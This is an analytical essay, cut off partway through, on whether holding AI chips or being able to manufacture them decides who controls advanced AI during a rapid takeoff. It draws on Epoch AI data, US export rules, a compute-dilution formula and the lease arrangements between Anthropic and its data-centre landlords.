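# Does the largest share of computing power decide who controls advanced AI at takeoff?

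## What compute share, chip production and takeoff mean

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Governments treat it as a strategic resource, much as they once treated oil or uranium. Some analysts expect a period, called takeoff, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI and progress accelerates sharply. They argue that whoever has the most chips running when takeoff begins will decide what the most advanced AI is and who gets to use it. On this view, having the chips matters more than being able to make them.

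The answer affects where a government should direct its money and diplomacy. If the chips already running decide who controls advanced AI, a government most urgently needs finished chips, buildings to put them in and electricity, and a factory that opens in six years hardly counts. If takeoff is slow or far off, the factories and the machines inside them determine who will have chips by the time it arrives. A version of this debate is under way in Washington. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 episode of a podcast on China and technology, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft argued for cutting off China's purchases of certain chipmaking machines. China bought about 90 of them a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate it could approach or even reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. Those purchases are alarming if takeoff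 is fifteen years away but hardly matter if it is three years away.

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip multiplies and adds huge quantities of numbers at once. A model is a long file of numbers called model weights. To train a model, engineers run examples through it, measure the error and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks on thousands of chips. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the same kind of arithmetic without adjusting the weights, and repeats that arithmetic for every answer.

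Research experiments are the less visible use of compute. Developers test ideas in many trial runs before they commit to a large one, and together these trials use a lot of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, based on press reports, were $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for running models. The split matters for takeoff because an owner can move many of its chips from one use to another. For example, a company could stop serving some of its customers and use those chips for experiments.

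### From design to electricity

Chip production starts with design. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer at firms with tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Chips from the American firm Nvidia made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips.

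A factory then prints the design onto a disc of silicon, layer by layer. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals etch away the material that the coating leaves exposed. The process takes hundreds of steps. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the finest features.

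The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) owns almost all the factories that make AI chips. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92%, though that figure comes from a 2021 study. TSMC is also building in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and its expanded American operations began in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Huawei, the exception, relies on a separate manufacturing chain because American restrictions cut it off from TSMC.

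A processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly, so each AI chip also carries stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of this memory, and Epoch AI judges that it was perhaps the tightest limit on chip output in late 2025. TSMC also does roughly 90% of the packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit.

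Finished chips go into servers, which go into data centres. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The last requirement is power. One chip draws around 1,000 watts, and a data centre needs about twice the combined draw of its chips because it also powers cooling and other equipment. No firm or country dominates power supply. The constraint is the wait for a grid connection, which Akimitsu reports is typically about five years for a new American power plant.

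Akimitsu also scored most of these steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares and reaches 10,000 for a pure monopoly. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Cloud computing, the business of renting out data centres, scores 1,410. Memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. Far fewer firms can make AI chips than can buy and operate them.

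### Stock and flow

Compute share is the fraction of the world's installed stock of AI compute that one country, company or project has at a given date. Chip production is the yearly flow of new chips, and the term includes the factories, machines and memory needed to make them.

Both need a common unit, since chips differ enormously in computing power. Analysts mostly use the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset on who owns the world's AI chips, converts chips to this unit by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million.

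H100-equivalents measure arithmetic performance but not memory, a known flaw because memory matters a great deal for running models. To satisfy American rules, Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with weak arithmetic performance but generous memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving a model to users.

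The faster chip production grows, the less an existing stock of chips matters. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the installed stock has grown at the same rate and nobody has retired old chips, the stock a year ago was 1/2.5, or 40%, of its present size, and 60% of the world's AI compute is less than a year old.

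By the same arithmetic, a country that starts with a share *s* of the stock and gets none of the new chips has a share of *s* / 2.5^*t* after *t* years. If it starts at 72%, it still has 57% after three months, but only 29% after a year. This is an extreme case, since no country is about to lose all its supply, but it shows that a large stock protects its holder for months rather than decades unless the holder can also keep getting new chips.

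### Making chips and deciding who gets them

A country can secure a supply of new chips without making them itself. The United States fabricates few of the leading AI chips, yet it strongly influences where most of them go. American firms design the chips and order their production, American companies are the biggest buyers, and the US government claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

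It used that authority on 16 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule described in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Anyone who supplies chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs an American licence if that data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule extends to factories too, so officials in Washington now decide what a plant in Taiwan may produce and for whom. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, explained in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the rule closes loopholes through which Chinese companies had been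 getting AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

Export licenses can give a country more computing power than its own factories produce. The think tank IFP found that the Nvidia H200 chips China stood to receive under another American rule would provide about four times the computing power that China's own factories could produce that year. Under that rule, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or reduce the factory capacity available to them.

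This power works only as well as officials enforce it, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will. It also depends on factories outside the United States. The U.S. government can redirect the output of a plant in Taiwan, but it could not replace that output if a war or a blockade stopped it.

### How large the national shares are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives the most recent estimate of national shares. It estimates that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The researchers combined customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, because customs records don't cover chips that never cross a border. The American share appears to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's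 yearly figures, puts it at 60% to 63% for 2022 to 2024, about 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026.

These are shares of what suppliers delivered over several years, which is close to compute share but not identical. Chips can take weeks or months to install after delivery, and some older ones are no longer used for frontier work. The shares are also totals for territories, and the chips in a territory have many owners, though a few very large companies own most of them.

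Smuggling is a bigger problem for the Chinese figure, because customs records depend on people reporting honestly. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

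If compute is counted by where the chips are, chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't add to China's share, even though the company can use them. ChinaTalk put such remote access at roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, but the introduction to its podcast on the new rule said two-fifths that same month, so these figures are uncertain.

The size of the American lead therefore depends on what one counts, though none of these counts puts China near parity. Epoch AI's figures imply a ratio of about seven to one. In October, Aqib Zakaria said on ChinaTalk that the United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents and China about one million, or thirty to one, but his figure for China covered only Chinese-designed chips inside the country. Adding almost another million for rented chips lowers the ratio to about fifteen to one.

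### Takeoff and control

Whether a lead of that size is decisive depends partly on how long takeoff lasts. Writers distinguish fast from slow takeoff but do not agree on a boundary. For a question about chips, it makes sense to compare the length of takeoff with the time it takes to add more of them. A fast takeoff is over within months. At the present rate of growth, the world's stock of compute would expand by only about a quarter in three months, so competitors would finish with roughly the chips they had at the start. A slow takeoff lasts years. Over three years the stock would grow more than fifteenfold, and the chips anyone had at the start would be a small fraction of the total.

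The fast case usually involves a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems find better algorithms and run them on a nearly fixed stock of chips. In the slow case, AI may also speed up chip design and manufacturing, which would give countries with chip factories an advantage over those without.

Control is the power to decide what advanced AI gets built, who may use it and for what. Owning chips doesn't guarantee that power, because the owner may have rented them out or may have to follow a government's orders.

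### Substitutes, and four questions for history

The claim about compute share also assumes that a rival with fewer chips cannot make up the difference in some other way. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same.

A family that wants to keep its house at 20 degrees can burn fuel or add insulation. If fuel becomes 10% more expensive relative to insulation and the family uses about 5% less fuel for each unit of insulation, the elasticity of substitution is about 0.5. If the family could not replace fuel at all, the elasticity would be zero. The elasticity also depends on how long the family has to adjust. It can do little except pay the higher price in the first week of a cold winter, but it can refit the whole house over ten years.

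In the standard model, where the elasticity of substitution is constant, a value below one means that the scarce input limits output, no matter how much of the other input is added. At one or above, there is no such limit. For AI research, the two inputs are compute and research effort, including effort by AI systems. If the elasticity between them is well below one, a rival with few chips stays behind however clever its researchers are. If it is above one, enough good research can make up for missing chips.

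An input's share of total cost is a poor guide to how much production depends on it. Akimitsu gives the example of gallium, a metal that makes up so little of the cost of the chips that need it that even a large rise in its price would hardly affect theirs. But China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and a manufacturer that cannot get any cannot make those chips at any price. Compute is both expensive and hard to replace. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown.

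Nobody has lived through an AI takeoff, so the nearest evidence comes from earlier struggles over a scarce input, among them uranium, oil, nitrates and rubber. Four questions make those cases comparable with one another and with AI:

1. Who held the input at the moment it mattered?
2. Who produced it? Where one state both held and produced it, the case cannot tell us which of the two counted. The useful cases are those in which holder and producer were different.
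3. How long did it take the side that went without to find a substitute, meaning anything that gave the same result with less of the scarce input? A substitute that arrives after the war has ended is no substitute.
4. What was the outcome, and did the input have much to do with it? States with plenty of a vital material have lost for other reasons, and states without it have sometimes managed.

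## The argument for holding chips over making them

The case for valuing installed chips above chip factories has four steps:

1. Compute limits AI progress, so a developer with more chips improves its AI faster.
2. Takeoff is over sooner than anyone can build a new chip factory.
3. Everyone therefore goes through takeoff with the chips already installed when it begins.
4. The largest holder of those chips therefore controls the most advanced AI.

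The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued along these lines when readers objected to its scenario for the late 2020s. In that scenario, takeoff reaches its crucial phase in 2027 and 2028, and China stays three to six months behind the United States. Critics thought the group had underrated China's talent and electricity supply. It replied that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and it expected little change through 2027. It thought China might make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if Washington kept enforcing its export controls loosely, and by the late 2030s if Washington enforced them strictly. Either date is too late for a takeoff in 2027, but the group accepted that China would be in a strong position if takeoff came in the 2030s.

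*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence that compute limits progress as mixed. The step from holding chips to controlling advanced AI assumes that the holder decides what runs on them. The two steps in between are about time, so data on factories and chip sales bear on them directly.

### How long takeoff might last

The AI Futures Project expects takeoff to last about 18 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that this period runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate assumes that the developer works at full speed, divides its compute as usual, and faces no regulation.

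A deliberate slowdown would lengthen takeoff, and chips would keep arriving throughout. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models installed compute as growing whatever a developer does, so a developer that pauses has more compute at each later level of capability than it would have had without the pause. Governments that agreed to slow AI down would therefore make the chips installed at the start less important.

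Takeoff could also go faster. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that, once AI systems have fully automated AI research, better software alone would produce more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year. It gives about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. These are informed guesses about something nobody has observed. They also cover only the speed of progress, not when it would end, so they are compatible with a takeoff of six months or of two years.

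### How long factories take

David Manheim, who writes on AI policy, argued in 2025 that policy on chip production would achieve little whether AI advanced quickly or gradually. If takeoff came soon, the location of the chips was already settled, because support for factories and power plants produces results over a decade and would change nothing before 2028. If AI advanced gradually, which he took to mean an extra 1% to 5% of economic growth a year by 2030, it would hardly matter who made the chips. They would go wherever buyers paid most, and restrictions would work like a tax, raising prices without stopping the trade. Most of the benefit would go to the countries that used AI.

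A specialist in chip export policy objected that "soon" and "gradual" leave out most of the possibilities. The specialist thought China was unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035, so chip restrictions could matter for any takeoff before then. Compute would matter even without a takeoff. With ten times China's compute and equally good models, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents. Manheim had suggested that cheap Chinese electricity might make up for less efficient chips. The specialist replied that cheap power doesn't help a developer that can't get enough chips.

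Erich Grunewald, who had likened compute to oil and steel capacity in *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, brought in lead times. He and Manheim disagreed about some of them:

| Step | Grunewald | Manheim |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and installing finished chips | 6 to 12 months | no figure |
| Developing a model on them | a further 6 to 18 months | no figure |
| Designing a leading AI chip | 18 to 24 months | over 3 years, with early planning |
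| Building a leading factory in Taiwan | 2 to 3 years | no figure |
| Building one in Arizona | 4 years | 5 years, from announcement to first chips |

Much of the disagreement is about which date to count from. Manheim counted TSMC's first Arizona plant from its announcement in May 2020. For chip design, he pointed to Nvidia's public plans, which already ran to a generation due in late 2028. He added that the Arizona plant opened with an older manufacturing process than the one TSMC had used in Taiwan since 2022, so even a factory that opens on time may not make the best chips.

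Chipmaking machines take the longest to develop. The Chinese company SMEE had worked on lithography for 23 years without producing an immersion machine, an older type that is much easier to make than EUV. China can buy some foreign machines, but not EUV ones. Grunewald thought the 2019 ban on EUV machines was clearly holding back the Chinese chipmaker SMIC by 2023. He expected a new ban on machines to reduce chip output by the late 2020s and to affect AI systems a year or two after that.

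Manheim expected China's state-backed investment to let it far outproduce the West if takeoff came after 2035. Grunewald doubted this, citing an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, against about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. He thought controls on this equipment could still restrict China's compute well into the 2030s and perhaps the 2040s.

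Manheim conceded that a policy adopted in 2025 could affect Chinese AI models by 2027 if it restricted chips, and by about 2030 if it restricted the machines that make them. He also moved substantially towards the view that who owns compute matters, because rented chips were a poorer replacement for owned ones than he had assumed, and American rules did keep Chinese companies from getting large amounts of compute. He concluded that export controls on chips probably would matter.

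Manheim did not concede the same for chip production. Grunewald had cited forecasters who expected AI to match the best human programmers in about 2029 or the early 2030s, and Manheim replied that if those forecasters were right, extra chips from 2030 onwards would come too late. (Those dates have since moved slightly earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).) A separate argument did persuade him that the location of factories matters more than he had thought. A buyer cannot reliably check a finished chip for a hidden back door, so American and Chinese companies each have a reason to avoid chips made under the other's government.

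For a takeoff within a few years, Manheim and Grunewald therefore both give finished chips more weight than new factories. Their figures also support the claim that takeoff would end before a new factory could be built. Even the fastest factory in the table takes two years, six months longer than the AI Futures Project's takeoff.

That comparison only covers factories begun when takeoff starts. A factory begun earlier may be finished in time to supply chips during takeoff. If takeoff runs from the start of 2029 to the middle of 2030, a four-year project begun in 2025 delivers chips for most of it, and one begun in 2027 delivers none. Output can also increase without a new processor factory. Packaging and memory, not processors, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. As long as that remains true, a new packaging or memory line can add finished chips.

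### How fast an installed share wears off

Even if nobody can build a new factory during takeoff, existing factories will keep producing chips. The claim that installed chips decide the outcome therefore depends on how quickly new chips reduce the old ones' share of total computing power. In the extreme case, a holder gets no new chips. Most holders keep getting some, and a slightly longer formula covers them.

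Let the world's installed stock of compute be 1 when takeoff begins, and let it grow by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the stock is *g*^*t*, of which *g*^*t* − 1 is new. A holder that starts with a share *s* and receives a fraction *f* of the new chips then has *s* + *f*(*g*^*t* − 1). Dividing by the size of the world stock gives its compute share:

share after *t* years = *s*/*g*^*t* + *f*(1 − 1/*g*^*t*)

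This is a weighted average of the holder's starting share, *s*, and its share of new supply, *f*. The starting share has a weight of 1/*g*^*t*, which is 1 at the beginning and falls quickly if *g* is large. If *f* equals *s*, the holder's share stays the same. Otherwise it moves towards *f*, and in the long run it depends only on *f*.

The formula ignores chips that owners retire. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years. In a stock that has tripled every year, chips more than three years old make up at most a twenty-seventh of the total, or about 4%, so ignoring retired chips hardly matters while growth is fast.

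Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The table assumes *g* = 3 and a starting share of 72%, which is the American share of new compute since 2022. The last row uses the American share of deliveries in the first half of 2026.

| Holder's share of new chips | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
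|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 24% | 14% | 8% |
| 50% | 67% | 57% | 54% | 52% |
| 78% | 73% | 76% | 77% | 77% |

Half of the new chips is enough to keep the holder above 50%, and with 78% of them it gains a little.

Suppose a rival starts with 10% and receives every new chip. It catches up when the world's stock has grown by 62%, because the new chips plus its original 10% then equal the leader's 72%. With a stock that triples every year, this takes a little over five months. If research depends on all the compute a developer has used since the start, the rival needs almost ten months to catch up. No country could redirect the world's entire chip supply overnight, so a lead of this size would take at least five months to disappear.

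### Growth rates and their effect

Growth in total computing capacity has slowed since 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, with data up to January 2026, put it at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the holder cut off from new chips has 28% left after a year instead of 24%, and the rival that receives every new chip overtakes it after six months.

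According to Epoch AI, growth in the flow of new chips has also slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, to 2.5-fold a year now. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Growth in the world's computing power depends on spending that may not last. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and said rapid growth was not guaranteed after that. If the world's compute only doubled each year, a holder with 72% and no new chips would still have 36% after one year.

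A different measure of compute weakens the argument for holding chips. Epoch AI's index of how well chips run AI agents accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. AI agents would do much of the research in a takeoff, so this may be the better measure. At that growth rate, a holder with 72% of the world's agent-running capacity who added no chips would have 16% after a year.

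### Between the stock and the factory

The argument conflates two limits on the length of takeoff. New factories are irrelevant only if takeoff lasts less than two to five years. For the installed stock of chips to decide the outcome by itself, takeoff must be much shorter than the time existing factories take to double that stock, which is about eight months at the 2025 growth rate and about nine months at the latest rate.

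A takeoff of 18 months falls between the two. Nobody could start and finish a factory in that time, yet between three-quarters and four-fifths of the chips in use at the end would be new. The most valuable asset is therefore a claim on the output of existing factories. Purchase contracts, chip designs and export rules provide that claim, while owning chips in a data centre or subsidising a plant that will open in 2031 does not. The United States is strong in all three, so the last row of the table is the most realistic one for it as long as the plants in Taiwan keep running.

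In a takeoff of only a few months, much of the new supply would be chips that buyers already had on order or in warehouses. Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take two. The chips not yet running would have added between a quarter and two-thirds to the computing power in use. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to put delivered hardware to work, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. A government that expects a very short takeoff might gain more from installing chips faster than from any new purchase.

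If production stops for everyone, *g* equals 1 and the formula gives *s* at every date, so shares stay fixed. Holding chips matters most in this situation, and a war that shut down Taiwan's factories would come close to it. But if only Chinese factories kept working, and they added a tenth to the world's stock in a year, China's share would rise from 10% to 18% and an American share of 72% would fall to 65%. China would also have to cope with the wider damage. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as the American one to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

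### One country, many projects

All these shares are national totals, but a developer can only use the chips assigned to its own work. The AI Futures Project, which stressed this point, thought the leading American project might have 15% to 20% of the world's compute in 2026 and 2027, because many companies share the American total. It assumed that China would put 10% of the world's compute, out of its 15%, into a single national project. On these estimates, a national lead of five to one becomes a lead of at most two to one between the two projects.

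Barath Harithas went further in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. He believed China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and could later match clusters several times larger. He expected this approach to fail once a single model needs millions of chips, because smuggled chips, weakened export versions and domestic chips would no longer add up to enough, and industrial scale would then decide the outcome.

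In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China may have bigger sites, but the estimate doesn't suggest that it has brought its chips together in the way Harithas expected.

American developers could also concentrate more of the existing chips in their AI projects. Epoch AI found that the five AI developers with the most compute, all American, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose advertisements and posts on social media. Each project's share of chips could therefore change a great deal during takeoff even if factories made no more chips.

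### Which kind of takeoff favours which asset

The value of each asset also depends on what AI systems are improving. Forethought, a research group, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design or chip production, and each improvement makes the next one easier.

In a software-only takeoff, the software loop runs on its own. The argument for holding chips is strongest here, provided the loop is quick, because nobody has to wait for new chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* points out that compute would probably keep growing in the background. If the loop took two years, new chips would have time to change everyone's share of compute.

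In the chip-design loop, AI systems design more powerful chips. Existing factories can make many of these, so the loop needs production slots but no new factories. Google's chips show how much a better design can add. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power shipped doubled. Newer models made up a larger share of shipments, so the average chip was about 20% more powerful than in the previous quarter. This loop favours companies that design chips and have secured capacity at a leading factory. It also increases *g*, so a holder that relies on its old stock falls behind sooner.

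In the production loop, AI systems and eventually robots build more factories, chipmaking machines and power plants. This is the slowest of the three loops, because it involves construction and heavy equipment, and it is the one that favors making chips over holding them. A country with few chips but a large manufacturing industry could take most of the new supply, and *f* would then matter far more than *s*. Chip factories, machine builders and electricity supply would become more valuable than a large stock of older chips.

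The loops can also combine. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports work by Davidson and colleagues, who modelled software and hardware research together and found that fast enough automation of both could set off an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Software would probably speed up first, because it has the shortest delays, and the advantage could then pass from those who hold chips to those who design and make them within a single takeoff. The initial chip holder might use its better AI to get ahead in chip design as well. But if its software gains ran out after a year, with the world's stock of chips still tripling annually, two-thirds of the chips then in use would have been installed after takeoff began.

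## Who commands a data centre: owners, tenants and governments

In practice, several parties share the decision about what runs on a data centre's chips. The argument for holding chips rests on the assumption that the holder makes that decision. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, contains more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the site, and SpaceX owns the chips. Since May 2026, xAI's competitor Anthropic has rented the entire site for its own model, Claude.

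Five parties can have a say over an AI chip:

- The chip owner can use it, rent it out, sell it or switch it off.
- The tenant rents the chip and chooses what runs on it until the lease ends.
- The developer holds the model weights and can run the model on any suitable chips it can find.
- The host state governs the place where the building stands, and can inspect, tax or seize what is inside.
- The licensing state decides which chips, and lately which models, may go abroad.

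In Memphis, Anthropic is both tenant and developer, and the United States is both host and licensing state. In a Gulf data centre, the host and the licensing state are different countries whose interests may diverge.

### Owners and users

At the end of 2025, the latest date in Epoch AI's ownership data, five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

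OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent almost everything they use. Epoch AI made rough estimates of what the five best-supplied developers had for their own AI work at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
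| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | mostly its own |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Meta, plus some rented |

OpenAI rented between 10% and 15% of all the AI compute then operating. Google owned more than twice as much, but about half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business and some of the rest to recommendation systems. Epoch AI could not tell whether DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had more compute than OpenAI. Meta also owned more than OpenAI rented, but its AI laboratory probably had less than OpenAI.

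The two big tenants own few chips, but the compute they use is growing faster than the world's total. Together they used 15% to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked through a simple case in which they start at 20% and their compute grows a third faster each year than the world's. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

Tenants would have to keep paying for the data centres they use. By November 2026 Anthropic had made commitments of about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. An estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the average cost of Anthropic's five largest deals at $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. That is more than twice the company's annual revenue at its mid-2026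 pace.

### What a lease is worth during takeoff

While a lease runs, the tenant decides how to use the chips. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of that went to serving customers, and that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic manages all its compute as one pool, so it could presumably move chips from serving customers to research without consulting their owners.

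How long it could keep doing so depends on the contract. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for capacity through 2029. From January 2027 in one agreement and March 2027 in the other, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. According to Parameter, Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short commitment and that it might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight".

Compute would be scarcer during a takeoff than at any time before it. A short takeoff favours whoever is using the chips when it starts, because the owner may not have time to take them back. If SpaceX gives Anthropic notice on the first day of an 18-month takeoff, SpaceX gets its chips back after three months and has them for the remaining fifteen. If takeoff lasts only three months, Anthropic keeps the chips to the end, provided SpaceX honours the contract.

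Musk has also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The companies' press release contained no such clause, and Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the contract has one. If it does, Musk's ability to reclaim the compute would depend largely on who decides what counts as harm.

SpaceX has reasons not to interfere with its tenant. According to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. SpaceX had also struggled to use Colossus 1 itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that delays in moving data and mismatched chips had hampered SpaceX's attempts to link the site to its other data centres. For a time, Colossus 1 did less for SpaceX's own AI than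 its number of chips would suggest.

Anthropic's other landlords have less freedom to leave. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly cannot be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The Amazon agreement runs until April 2036. But all three companies also compete with Anthropic. If one of them thought the next few months would settle the future of AI, it could break the contract, keep the chips and argue about damages in court. Losing the trust of its other tenants would be a strong deterrent in ordinary business, but perhaps a weaker one in a takeoff.

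A developer evicted from a data centre still has its model's weights. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anthropic could lose access to the Memphis data centre and still run Claude elsewhere. But it would have fewer chips for the experiments that produce the next model during takeoff, so keeping the weights would do much less to protect its future position.

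Some developers give up part of their control by choice. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI gets a share of the revenue but does not operate the chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total compute would be around 25% higher if it included the compute Microsoft uses this way.

A few people can also control the developer itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. He concluded that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely and, with the employees' votes, overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern it. If Anthropic had the most advanced AI after takeoff, a small group of people might decide what to do with it.

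### One project or a whole country

A country's share of computing power is a poor guide to the size of any one project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, for example, one country has five times as much computing power as another, but the gap between the leading projects is at most two to one.

That narrow gap depends on the assumption that China pools its chips while American companies stay separate. Before any pooling, the group estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. It then assumed that China would start pooling its chips in 2026 and have two-thirds of them, or 10% of the world's compute, in one national effort by 2027. The group called these assumptions conservative because relaxing any of them widens the American lead.

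Later figures change the result, and the direction of the change depends on how one counts China's chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, not counting smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. With two-thirds of that, the merged project would have about 3.5%, and OpenAI's 10% to 15% would be three or four times as large. If China has about 10% of the world's compute, as the broader estimate of national shares suggests, the merged project would have nearly 7% and OpenAI roughly twice as much.

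The US government could also merge projects. The five developers in the table together had roughly 40% of operating compute. If merged, they would have four times as much as the Chinese project in the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the US would regain most of its national advantage. A country's share of compute is therefore best read as the most its government could bring together if companies obeyed it.

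### What a government can order

American officials showed in June 2026 how quickly they could override a developer. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing (CyberScoop, *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*). A week later, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5.

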